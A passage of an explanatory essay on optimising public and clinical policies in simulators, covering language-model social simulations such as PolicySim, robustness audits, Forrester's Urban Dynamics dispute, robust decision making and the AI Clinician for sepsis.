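An ablation removes the part of the rule that supposedly matters and checks whether the benefit disappears. Proportional sharing is the formula with the influence of the fund removed, and in the second experiment it produced lower earnings and more inequality. This is good evidence that the changing weight helps, but it doesn't show that the weight has to follow the fund so closely, because the team tried no other exponent on people. A stricter test would set each group's weight from a different group's fund, so that offers were just as generous on average but unconnected to the group's own fund. If players did equally well, the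 proposed mechanism would be wrong.

Simulations with virtual players predicted the formula's results before the trial, even though the formula wasn't in the players' training data. An explanation invented to fit old data would have had no particular reason to predict them correctly. The prediction was fairly broad, however, and other formulas might have passed the same test. A rule that switched from proportional to equal shares at 190 coins would make similar offers most of the time, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their formula isn't the only one that could work.

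Each experiment used new groups, so the formula wasn't tailored to the people who tested it. But all the participants came from one recruitment website and lived in Britain or the United States, and the team collected no information on their age, sex or background. A much harder test would be to write down the predictions, then run the same game among people who share a real irrigation system or fishing ground.

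### What small online games leave unknown

A coin in the common-fund game was worth £0.008, so the whole fund was worth £1.60. A player shut out for five rounds lost roughly 57p of sustainable earnings. A family that lost its irrigation water for five weeks could lose its crop, and might steal water, sue or move away before the rule readmitted it. The formula works by letting exclusion last until the fund recovers, so its effect on people who can't wait that long is a central question, which the experiments couldn't answer.

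The games also lasted only minutes. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, found in a similar game that a default encouraging people to take less from a shared resource reduced extraction only temporarily. The fourth common-fund experiment suggests that the rule holds up over three games in one sitting, but it doesn't test what happens over years, when people can learn to exploit the rule. For example, under the formula, a player who expects the fund to be full next round can return nothing this round and still receive an equal share. The virtual players could reproduce this kind of cheating only to the extent that people in the recorded games had tried it.

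Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know a planner will learn from their behaviour may act strategically during data collection to influence the final policy. They also note that imitation can't predict a change in what a whole group does, such as the sudden spread of telephones once enough people had one. Experiments with groups of four strangers can't reproduce effects that appear only at scale.

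The players had no way to talk to one another, agree on rules or vote to exclude someone. Koster and colleagues left these options out to learn what a planner could achieve without them. Elinor Ostrom's research on real commons, which they cite, found that communities often manage shared resources through such arrangements. An outside planner might strengthen these arrangements, or weaken them by taking over decisions that people used to make together. An experimenter could test this by letting some groups talk and set their own penalties, with and without the formula, and measuring whether the formula still helps.

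## Policies optimised on simulated populations of language models

The virtual players in the common-fund study were networks trained on human games, and they could only return coins. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play people who read the news, argue and choose whom to follow. Researchers now fill simulated societies with these models and use the simulations to search for policies. This lets them study questions that depend on conversation, such as what a social media platform should show its users. It also creates a new kind of artifact, because a language model's behaviour can change with the layout of the text that describes the person it is playing.

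### How PolicySim works

*PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated social network where a platform could test its rules before imposing them on real users. The network holds up to 1,000 agents, which all run on the same small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but differ in persona and memory.

The agent's persona describes a real Twitter user's likely occupation, interests, writing style and habits of interaction, based on the user's posts and account data. The agent stores short summaries of what it reads. When a new post arrives, it retrieves summaries on similar subjects, favouring recent ones. In each round the agent sees posts from accounts it follows, posts the platform recommends, and headlines. It can then post, repost, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing.

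Huang and colleagues used training as well as instructions to make the agents realistic. They first trained the model to reproduce what real users had written and done in response to events. They then gave it pairs of responses, one from the real user and one that the original model had invented, and trained it to prefer the real one.

The policy search uses a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks actions by their features. Here, an action is showing a particular post to a particular user. One neural network predicts the reward, and a second predicts how much the first will underestimate it. The system picks the actions with the highest sum of the two predictions, so it tries those that look good and those it may have underestimated. Adding the second prediction does the opposite of the pessimism penalty described earlier. It helps the optimiser learn about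 the simulator, but it doesn't keep the search close to situations where the simulator resembles real users.

One objective was to get people with opposing views to interact without insulting each other. The reward for each recommendation is

$$r=\frac{|s_{\text{sender}}-s_{\text{receiver}}|}{2}\times h\times\max(0,\;1-4\tau)$$

Each $s$ is a user's stance from −1 to 1, $h$ is a weight for the type of reaction, and $\tau$ is the reaction's toxicity, which an automated tool scores from 0 to 1. A reaction with a toxicity of 0.25 or more contributes nothing.

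In a simulated debate about anti-abortion legislation, the learned policy raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In a separate test, 20% of users began by posting a misleading message about gun registration. A policy that controlled whose posts others could see cut the measured spread of misinformation from 40% to 24%.

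In the abortion debate, the agents' average stance was 0.01 without the policy and 0.38 with it, where 1 means full support for the legislation. The objective has no term for the average stance, so the optimiser could move the whole population towards one side without penalty. Huang and colleagues also credit the policy with reducing the spread of opinion, but the standard deviation was 0.47 without it and 0.48 with it.

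### What the validation compares with what

Huang and colleagues compared the agents' posts and actions with those of real Twitter users. The trained agents chose the same action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same model before training and 36.1% for random choice. The standard deviations were about 20 points for the trained agents and 27 for the untrained model, so the gain from training could be noise. The trained agents' posts were also closer in meaning to real ones.

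The comparison is much weaker for opinion across the whole network. The researchers fed the agents news from June 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The agents' average support for anti-abortion legislation dropped and then slowly recovered, which the researchers say mirrors the "expected public opinion trajectory", but they didn't compare it with polls. Even a match with polls would be hard to interpret, because the model came out in 2024 and its training text probably covers how people reacted.

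Huang and colleagues tested the optimised policies only inside the simulator. The policy for the abortion debate depends on how people react to opposing views that they would not normally see, and neither comparison measures that. A 2018 field experiment that the paper cites would be a suitable test. Christopher Bail's team paid American Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other political side, and Republicans who did so became more conservative. If PolicySim's agents reproduced that result, its forecasts about cross-party contact would deserve more trust.

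### Predictions that came true

Language models have predicted some human responses very well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The 476 predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have read about. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024) built an agent for each of 1,052 Americans from an interview of about two hours. The agents matched their subjects' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the subjects matched their own answers two weeks later.

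Given this record, a government with fifty draft letters to late taxpayers and the budget to trial five would be sensible to use a simulation to help choose the five. Simulations can also test things that would be wrong to test on people, such as how far a false rumour spreads. Without a simulation, platforms usually try a change on some of their users and discover any harm only after those users have suffered it.

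But the two successes concern people who answer questions alone. In a simulated society, one agent's output becomes another's input, round after round, and an optimiser looks for policies unlike those in any survey. A high correlation can also hide errors in the size of effects. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would be perfect, but a policy whose costs exceed its benefits could still appear worthwhile.

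### A persona in bullet points

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identically configured agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times under each condition, using four language models. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

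Ye and colleagues wrote their agents' persona as a short paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table. The persona was a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agents' cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. With DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 point.

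The team's October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), puts the fall for GPT-5.2 at 75.2 points, from 98.2% to 23.0%, and gives the other comparisons with the paragraph:

| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | −75 | −78 | −36 | −1 |
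| Table | −1 | −14 | −36 | −8 |

The three versions differ slightly in content. The paragraph mentions staying competitive in passing, while the list makes it a separate instruction. But the table includes the same instruction in the same words as the list, and GPT-5.2 agents given the table still cooperated in 97% of rounds. The layout must therefore account for most of the difference in cooperation between the list and the table.

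Testing the agents one at a time would have been misleading. Against a fixed opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than those with the paragraph. This is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the agents with the table must have defected almost every time and those with the paragraph almost never. Yet when two agents with the table played each other, they cooperated nearly as much as two with the paragraph. The list, by contrast, had a larger effect when the agents played each other. It changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 percentage points, compared with an average of 27 against four fixed opponents.

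Other changes had smaller effects. GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19 points when Ye and colleagues described the same game in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person. Changing how the history of play was displayed shifted cooperation by at most 6 points.

The second experiment simulated an echo chamber, a network where people mostly interact with those who share their views. Over 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI could post, repost, reply or stay silent. In the May study, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54% when the researchers started from a network with slightly more links between such agents. The share was 76% when supporters of regulation were placed in the best-connected positions, and 69% when opponents were.

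In October the team also rewrote the agents' profiles from bullet points into prose. GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but the share of their replies and reposts directed at people with other views rose by 5 percentage points. An index of clustering by opinion fell by 0.19. In the May study, going from the least to the most clustered starting network had changed a similar index by 0.15. Reformatting the profiles therefore affected clustering at least as much as the social structure the simulation was meant to study.

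### Robustness audits and the ladder of claims

A *robustness audit* tests whether a simulated result survives reasonable changes in how the researchers built the simulation. Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a checklist for these audits. It separates changes to the simulated society (such as its network, its size, the agents' memory or the language model they run on) from changes to the text that presents the society to the agents (such as its layout, wording or order).

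Before running an audit, researchers should state their claim, list the changes they will try and say which results must stay the same for the claim to hold. If the claim fails under one of those changes, the interpretation depends on whether the change corresponds to anything in the world. Real networks differ in how clustered they are, so an echo chamber that appears only in clustered networks may be a sound finding with a limited scope. A result that depends on bullet points in a prompt comes from the implementation, because they correspond to nothing in society.

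The audit should also be stricter for more ambitious claims, which Ye and colleagues arrange on three levels:

- **Exploration.** A researcher who only wants hypotheses should check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.
- **Mechanism.** A claim about why something happens, for example that recommendations cause polarisation, has to survive changes to the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way of measuring the outcome.
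- **Policy.** A claim that an intervention works needs the strictest audit, because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast.

Ye and colleagues name PolicySim as an example of policy-level work. To audit it, a researcher could rewrite the personas as prose or tables, replace the language model and rerun the search. If the new search produced very different recommendations, the original policy would be a product of the setup.

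Ye and colleagues accept that all empirical methods are sensitive to arbitrary choices, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this and researchers who build simulators on language models have not. A more serious problem is that testing every combination of changes would be too expensive. They suggest concentrating on the changes most likely to affect the claim, but their own results suggest that these are hard to guess. In May, GPT-5.2's echo chamber grew stronger when agents saw ten posts instead of five, and the probability that an agent was active made no significant difference. In October, the number of posts had almost no effect, while the probability of being active had a clear effect. The October analysis used paired runs, which can detect smaller effects, but this doesn't explain why the effect of the number of posts nearly vanished, so audits need to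 be replicated too.

An audit also can't detect an error that every version of the simulation shares. If language models are more polite than people in every format, a policy that relies on politeness will pass the audit. Ye and colleagues accept this and say that claims about human behaviour need their own evidence from humans.

### Tests on models the search never used

A stricter check uses a *held-out model*, a simulator that played no part in the search. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (October 2026) set out such a test for economic policy in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*. A small language model reads the state of a simulated economy and a summary of recent economic news, then chooses a policy lever, such as the interest rate, and how far to move it. The simulator calculates the next quarter and returns a score. Dubey and colleagues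 connected six standard macroeconomic models in this way, to train the language model on some and test it on the rest. They also plan to test it on pandemic scenarios and on surprise decisions by the European Central Bank.

The paper gives the design and hypotheses, but its tables for the trained policies contain placeholders instead of results, so nobody yet knows what transfers. Dubey and colleagues expect training on several models to help on a held-out one, but say it can't correct errors in the models themselves. One of the six models, Galí–Smets–Wouters, extends another, Smets–Wouters, so success on one after training on the other would be weak evidence. The pandemic scenarios are partly a test against another model, because their outcomes come from a simulation of the world economy.

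The paper does report results for actions the researchers chose by hand. Their score adds up how far inflation, output and other targets stray from their desired values, so lower is better. In a simulated recession, cutting interest rates, the textbook response, worsened the score from 216 to 248. In a simulation with both high inflation and weak output, a small rate rise improved the score slightly under weights that emphasised inflation, while a larger rise under standard weights worsened it. Dubey and colleagues attribute such reversals to the short period over which they scored each action, since a policy's harms appear before its benefits. An optimiser trained on that score might learn never to cut rates in a recession, a policy that would surprise economists but would be an artifact of the objective.

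### Locating the error

Errors in a simulated economy may come from how individuals behave, how their actions add up or how markets respond. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the error separately for individuals, groups and the whole economy. Its simulated households are neural networks trained on American survey data from 2014 to 2018. They are more like the virtual players than like PolicySim's agents, but the method would work for either.

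For 2020–2024, the simulated and real distributions of household consumption overlap by 94.9%, but much of the match comes from the data, because each prediction starts from what the household actually consumed in an earlier interview. Changes in behaviour are much harder to predict. On a scale where 1 is the error from predicting the same average change for every household, the model's error was 0.88 for consumption and 0.94 for hours worked. The model also largely missed people without jobs. In the real sample, 24.1% worked no hours, but the model predicted zero or less for only about 7%.

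For the whole economy, Mi and colleagues tried over 500 sets of parameters and kept the one that best fitted the years 2015–2019. They then scored it again under new conditions:

| Where they scored the chosen parameters | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Simulation runs used in the search, 2015–2019 | 45.1% |
| New simulation runs, same years | 33.0% |
| New simulation runs, 2020–2025 | 16.8% |

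The first drop is due to the optimiser's curse, since only the random draws changed. The second arises because the parameters suited one period better than the next. An analyst who reported only the top row would have overstated the gain in later years by a factor of nearly three.

Mi and colleagues also compared their simulator with an established economic model of government borrowing. In both, borrowing early raised consumption and lowered investment. Productive capital then fell by 1.5% in the established model but didn't change in theirs, because the whole fall in investment came from firms' inventories. No real data exist for this hypothetical policy, so the comparison can't show which model is right. Economists could test the point on which the models differ by measuring how inventories and factories respond when a government borrows.

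The paper's most striking policy result looks fragile given these errors. A language model that tested tax policies in the simulator before choosing one achieved 8.9% higher simulated GDP by 2025 than one that chose without testing. The model that tested policies mostly chose lower taxes, and simulated people responded by working 13.3% more hours. The gain therefore depends on changes in hours worked, which the simulator predicts worst, and Mi and colleagues measured it in the same simulator the language model had used for planning.

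### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Suppose that $n$ models each predict a policy's effect, that their errors all have the same variance, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The average prediction is then as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

models with independent errors. If $\rho$ is 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is ever worth more than two.

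Repeated runs of one model are the extreme case, because every run has the same errors about human behaviour. Ye and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88 points for the fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation. Another thousand runs would narrow the interval without adding any information about human beings.

Models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

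In the persona experiment, three models from three companies all cooperated much less when their persona was a bulleted list. If a researcher had written one group's personas as paragraphs and another's as lists, all three models would have shown a large difference between the groups that was due only to formatting. Only DeepSeek's model would have cast doubt on that result, and a majority vote would have overruled it.

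Agreement among language models that share training data can help check for one model's quirks, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence about people. Similarly, robust decision making, which looks for policies that do acceptably under many models, protects against an error only if some of the models don't share it. Analysts can estimate the correlation between the models' errors, $\rho$, by having several models predict the results of unpublished experiments on similar policies and checking whether they err in the same direction. If they do, even a small trial with people may be more useful than another model.

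## Forrester's city model and the dispute over its housing advice

A simulation built on language models is hard to inspect, but experts can disagree for decades even about a model whose equations are all published. In 1969 Jay Forrester, an engineer and professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Urban Dynamics*, a book about a computer model of a city. In the model, building low-cost housing made the poor worse off, and demolishing some of it helped them.

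Forrester thought of policies himself rather than using an optimiser, then ran them in the model and compared the results. Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019) quotes a history by Kevin Baker that mentions a hundred or more such experiments and a model with 150 equations and 200 parameters. A person who tries a hundred policies by hand can end up exploiting a model's errors much as an optimiser does, so Forrester's surprising results need the same scrutiny.

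### How housing makes the simulated city poorer

Forrester had not studied cities before. He began the project in 1968 with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who had just joined MIT, and aimed to model a typical American city rather than a particular one. *An Answer From the Computer* (Frazier, 1971) lists the nine quantities the model tracks: new, mature and declining businesses; the numbers of managers, skilled workers and *underemployed* people; and the homes for each of those three groups. The underemployed are mostly unskilled people with part-time work or none. In the model, homes pass to poorer groups as they age, and ageing businesses offer fewer jobs.

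Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, explained urban decline as a feedback loop:

1. As buildings age, the city gains cheap housing and loses jobs.
2. The cheap housing attracts poor people from elsewhere, until they far outnumber the jobs open to them.
3. The housing occupies land that firms could use, and the area's poverty puts employers off, so few new jobs appear.
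4. As the area gets poorer, people demand more low-cost housing, and the cycle repeats.

Poor people keep arriving until the city is no more attractive to them than anywhere else. Any improvement therefore brings in more people until something else, such as the chance of a job, gets worse.

Forrester tested four popular programmes over 50 simulated years. By Frazier's account, even a free training scheme that turned 5% of the underemployed into skilled workers each year lost almost all its benefit to new arrivals. Federal aid raised the number of underemployed people by 8% and the number per available job by 9%. Low-cost housing did the most damage. It was meant to house 5% of the underemployed each year but managed only half of that because land and labour ran short. Even so, it drew in so many people that taxes rose and new firms stayed away.

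Forrester recommended removing 5% of the housing for the underemployed each year and giving the land to new industry. The resulting housing shortage would limit migration, so the new jobs would go to people already in the city, who could then move up into skilled work. Shellard (1971), who reviewed the book for an actuaries' newsletter, found it somewhat surprising that demolition had generally favourable results.

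### The assumptions behind the result

It is easier to see which assumptions matter in an invented city with only three quantities: homes $H$, jobs $J$ and poor residents $P$, each starting at 100. Suppose the city's attraction depends equally on homes per resident and jobs per resident, and people move in or out until it matches the attraction of other cities, which is 1:

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{P}\times\frac{J}{P}}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\sqrt{HJ}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{J}{P}=\sqrt{\frac{J}{H}}$$

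| | Homes | Jobs | Poor residents | Homes per resident | Jobs per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| This city builds homes | 120 | 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| It clears homes and firms use the land | 80 | 120 | 98 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| It clears homes and the land stays empty | 80 | 100 | 89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Every city builds homes | 120 | 100 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

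The second and third rows reproduce Forrester's surprise. Building homes leaves fewer jobs per resident, and clearing them for industry leaves more.

In the fourth row, jobs per resident rise by 12% without any new jobs, because about a tenth of the poor residents have left. An analyst whose objective was to maximise that ratio would count this as a success and never learn what happened to the people who left.

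The last row reverses the conclusion about building. If every city builds, nobody has a reason to move, so residents keep their jobs and get more housing. Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, raises this objection to Forrester's model, arguing that if the federal government pays for low-cost housing, most cities will get some and no city will become much more attractive than the rest. Forrester's own theory allows for this, since he wrote that urban programmes can succeed if they raise the quality of life in the whole country.

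The result also depends on housing strongly attracting migrants. If only jobs attracted people to the invented city, $P$ would always equal $J$, and building homes would do no harm. John Kain, a Harvard professor whom Frazier cites, thought Forrester had overstated this effect.

In Forrester's theory, migration keeps every city about equally attractive to the poor, so demolition also can't make their lives much better overall than they would be elsewhere. It improves their job prospects but makes housing scarcer. His case for demolition therefore depends heavily on how many underemployed people move up into skilled jobs, which the invented city leaves out.

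### Suburbs and data

In Forrester's model, people moved between the city and a limitless outside world. Critics objected that the model had no suburbs. This matters for the third row of the table, because a new factory on cleared land may hire commuters. Louis Alfeld, who directed the urban dynamics programme at MIT from 1970 to 1975, later wrote in *Urban dynamics* that Boston's plans had led to well-paid office jobs for suburban commuters, while poorer residents lacked the education to get them. He saw this as a failure to follow the model's advice, but it also shows that new jobs in a city needn't go to its poor.

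The longest argument was about data. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group $210,000 for a two-year effort to validate the model, and appointed a committee of urban experts that included some of his harshest critics. According to Alfeld, the committee would accept no relationship without published data or solid references, so it rejected essentially everything. Forrester's group asked the committee to suggest alternative hypotheses to test. HUD answered that the committee's failure to correct a hypothesis it found weak was not evidence for that hypothesis.

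Forrester replied that HUD was judging his model by the standards of another kind of modelling. He had argued in 1971 that the main problem was people's inability to work out the consequences of what they already knew, rather than a shortage of data. Legislators also rely on models, he wrote, but keep them in their heads, where nobody can examine the assumptions. His colleague Alan Graham explained how to set parameters without fitting the whole model to past statistics. In *Parameter Formulation and Estimation in System Dynamics Models*, he recommends that each parameter describe something observable in the real system, so that a modeller can estimate it from detailed records.

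These replies make a good case for writing assumptions down, and Graham's method suits a parameter such as the life of a building. But they do much less to show that the city model was right, because a computer can correctly work out the consequences of a false assumption about migration. Alfeld concedes that his group had no hard data, apart from census figures and a few newspaper stories, to show that the model reproduced the history of Lowell, the Massachusetts mill town where they first applied it.

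### What happened when critics changed the model

Because Forrester had published his equations, critics could test how changing them affected the results. Jaeckel (1972), in *Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, argued that a model's predictions should be judged by the assumptions that determine them, and varied the model's rates and structure to identify those assumptions. Gray, Pessel and Varaiya (1972), in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, ran their own experiments on rent control, labour requirements and changes to key parameters. They also made specific criticisms of the model and some general remarks on validating large models.

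Jarzynka's tests show why rerunning the model is worthwhile. When a city in Forrester's model builds subsidised housing, a multiplier makes it up to three times as attractive to the underemployed, on top of the effect of having more homes. Jarzynka thought this far too strong. But when she removed the multiplier, fewer underemployed people came and the programme's results otherwise barely changed. The assumption may well be wrong, but it isn't what makes the housing programme fail in the model.

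She also noticed that the model counts derelict homes as available, which helps to explain why its stagnant city has a surplus of cheap housing. When she counted them separately, the surplus became a shortage. Fewer poor people moved in and unemployment among them fell, but little else changed, and she concluded that the result was no reason to reject the model. The result still weakens Forrester's description of poor areas as places with too much housing, because uninhabitable homes are not part of the supply.

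The most damaging test came from a rival model in Rider's *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (1972). Rider started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of New York's housing market, using city data on the housing stock, rents, operating costs and returns on capital. Over a range of parameter values, restricting construction and demolishing slums drove the poor out of the city, as Forrester had found, but had little effect on the number of jobs or on upward mobility, the benefits that were supposed to justify the demolition. This result is close to the fourth row of the table.

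### The choice of objective

Some of the disagreement would have remained even if everyone had accepted the equations. Gregory Ingram, one of the leading critics, complained that Forrester never stated his criteria for comparing programmes. Forrester didn't think the choice of criteria mattered much. In a 1971 paper, he wrote that the four popular programmes ranged from neutral to detrimental "almost irrespective of the criteria used for judgment". When he revised the paper in 1995, he dropped the "almost" and changed "detrimental" to "highly detrimental".

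That is hard to accept as a general claim. In the invented city, building homes reduces jobs per resident but also reduces crowding, so a council that cares most about crowding should build. Jarzynka suggests judging policies by minimum living standards, or by who gains and who loses. By either standard, a policy that works by making housing scarce does serious harm, which must be weighed against any new jobs.

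Some opponents had no interest in the evidence. *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* includes Forrester's recollection that a professor of social science at MIT told him it didn't matter whether he was right or wrong. But Forrester won over people who had worked with the urban poor. Eugene Callender, a past president of the New York Urban Coalition, told an interviewer that he had been extremely hostile at first and needed several nights to appreciate the ideas.

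### Evidence on the separate links

The loop is as easy to check as the mechanism behind the common-fund formula, because anyone can measure housing, migration, land use and jobs. The evidence so far supports some links better than others.

Concord, a small town near Boston, used Forrester's ideas to stop growing. It bought developable land and limited its utility network. Alfeld reports that its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500 between 1970 and 1990, while the price of a three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to over $300,000, about double the general rise in prices. House prices also boomed elsewhere in Massachusetts, but restricting housing can evidently keep people out. In Concord it did so by making the town too expensive for most young families.

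New low-cost housing doesn't necessarily draw in poor people from other cities. Jarzynka cites a 1976 study of *vacancy chains*, which traces who moves into a new home, who moves into the home they left, and so on. The cheaper homes in these chains were more likely to go to people who already lived in the city, and the newcomers tended to have higher incomes. Public construction may also add fewer homes than it builds. The economists Todd Sinai and Joel Waldfogel compared American towns and cities with different amounts of subsidised housing, and estimated in 2005 that three subsidised homes displace two that private builders would have provided. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of subsidies from other differences between places, but if the estimate is roughly right, a programme of 3,000 subsidised homes adds only about 1,000 to the supply.

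In 2019 Rebecca Diamond and Tim McQuade published a study of buildings financed by the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, the main American subsidy for constructing low-rent homes. They compared changes in house prices very close to each new building with changes slightly further away. Prices within a tenth of a mile rose by about 6.5% in the poorest neighbourhoods and fell by about 2.5% in richer neighbourhoods with few minority residents. The rise in poor neighbourhoods is the opposite of what would happen if low-rent housing set off a downward spiral there. But the study measured effects over only a few streets, so the buildings could still have affected jobs or migration across the city.

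Lowell is the best case for Forrester on land and jobs. In the early 1970s the city had 12% unemployment and almost no free land. On the advice of Alfeld's group, it refused to let a school take over an empty factory. Six months later the computer company Wang bought the building and brought 1,000 jobs. Alfeld is sure that the model helped but admits that nobody could separate its influence from everything else happening in Lowell.

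Detroit is the counterexample. According to Jarzynka, it had built far less public housing than most cities and had cleared large sites near transport links for industry, but firms didn't come, and by the 1990s it had about 60,000 empty lots. Car makers had moved to places with cheaper labour. Forrester could answer that his model deliberately leaves out shocks from the wider economy. But a city deciding whether to demolish housing needs to know whether firms will want the land, and that depends on the wider economy.

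Eric Chyn studied public housing in Chicago, where the authorities demolished some buildings in the 1990s and left others nearby standing. He compared children from the two sets of buildings and reported in 2018 that the displaced children were 9% more likely to have a job as young adults and earned 16% more. So demolition can help poor families, which is the most surprising part of Forrester's advice. But these families benefited from vouchers that helped them pay rent in less poor neighbourhoods, whereas Forrester's policy works by making housing scarce and putting factories on the land. A government that followed his policy without offering vouchers would have no reason to expect Chyn's result.

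### Robust decision making

A city council in 1972 had Forrester's model, Rider's model and very little of this evidence. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a method for such situations, *robust decision making*, in a 2003 book for the policy research institute RAND. The analyst collects models that represent rival theories, without trying to settle which is true, and chooses a range of values for their uncertain parameters. She runs each policy through all of them, which can take thousands of runs. She then looks for the conditions under which a policy fails, tries to improve it for those conditions, and prefers policies that do tolerably well in most of the runs.

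Here is a small example with invented numbers. Each entry is the change in the number of poor residents with steady jobs, in thousands.

| Policy | Firms use cleared land and hire residents | Cleared land stays empty | Firms use the land but hire commuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old housing for industry | +6 | −5 | −4 |
| Repair old housing and train residents | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Anyone who picks the top score will choose clearance, whether by running an optimiser on the first model or by looking for the largest number in the table. Robust decision making favours repair, which does some good in every model. Repair falls short of the better policy by at most 4, if the first model is true, whereas clearance can fall short by 6.

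If firms really would use the cleared land and hire residents, the council's caution in choosing repair means 4,000 fewer jobs. A council that wants to maximise the expected number of jobs, and thinks the other two models equally likely, should choose clearance if it gives the first model a probability above about 58%. Clearance fails when residents don't get jobs on the cleared land, so somebody should visit sites that other cities have cleared and count how many local residents work there.

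The method's main weakness is that the set of models may omit the true one. All three models in the table concern what happens on cleared land, and none includes landlords. If repairs let landlords raise rents, poor residents may have to leave and lose their jobs, which could make repair worse than clearance. Thousands of extra runs with different parameters would not reveal this possibility. Likewise, Forrester's model has no suburbs, and changing its 200 parameters cannot add them.

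The verdict also depends on who chooses the models. If Forrester's supporters added three slightly different versions of the first model, clearance would do well in four models out of six. As with the related macroeconomic models in the held-out test, near-copies shouldn't count as separate support. An opponent can also invent a model in which any given policy fails. A sensible rule is to ask each side for the causal theory it believes, in a form others can run, along with the evidence for it. Rider did roughly this for New York, and Forrester's group had asked the HUD committee to do it for the whole model.

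## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

An analyst can learn a policy from records of past decisions and their outcomes. A welfare office, for example, records which claimants its caseworkers sent on training courses and who later found work, and police forces and schools keep similar records. In each case, the people who made the decisions knew things they never wrote down, and they may rarely have tried the action an optimiser now proposes. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in medicine, where the records are unusually detailed.

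### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to derive doses from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

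The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients into 750 states, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. They built a simulator by counting how often each action in each state led to each other state. The optimiser then used the simulator to search for the best action in every state, with a reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

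The resulting policy, the "AI Clinician", recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals, where patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a news report, stated that the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

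A value of 84.5 is hard to believe. On a scale from −100 to 100, it implies that roughly 8% of patients or fewer would die, whereas 16.4% of these patients had died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. Nobody had treated a patient with the policy, so the estimate depended entirely on a method for scoring the policy with old records.

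### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's value from decisions that people made under an old one. The usual approach is to give more weight to patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. If doctors gave the recommended dose to a quarter of the patients in some state, each of those patients counts four times, to stand in for the three who received something else. Over a whole stay the weights multiply:

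$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

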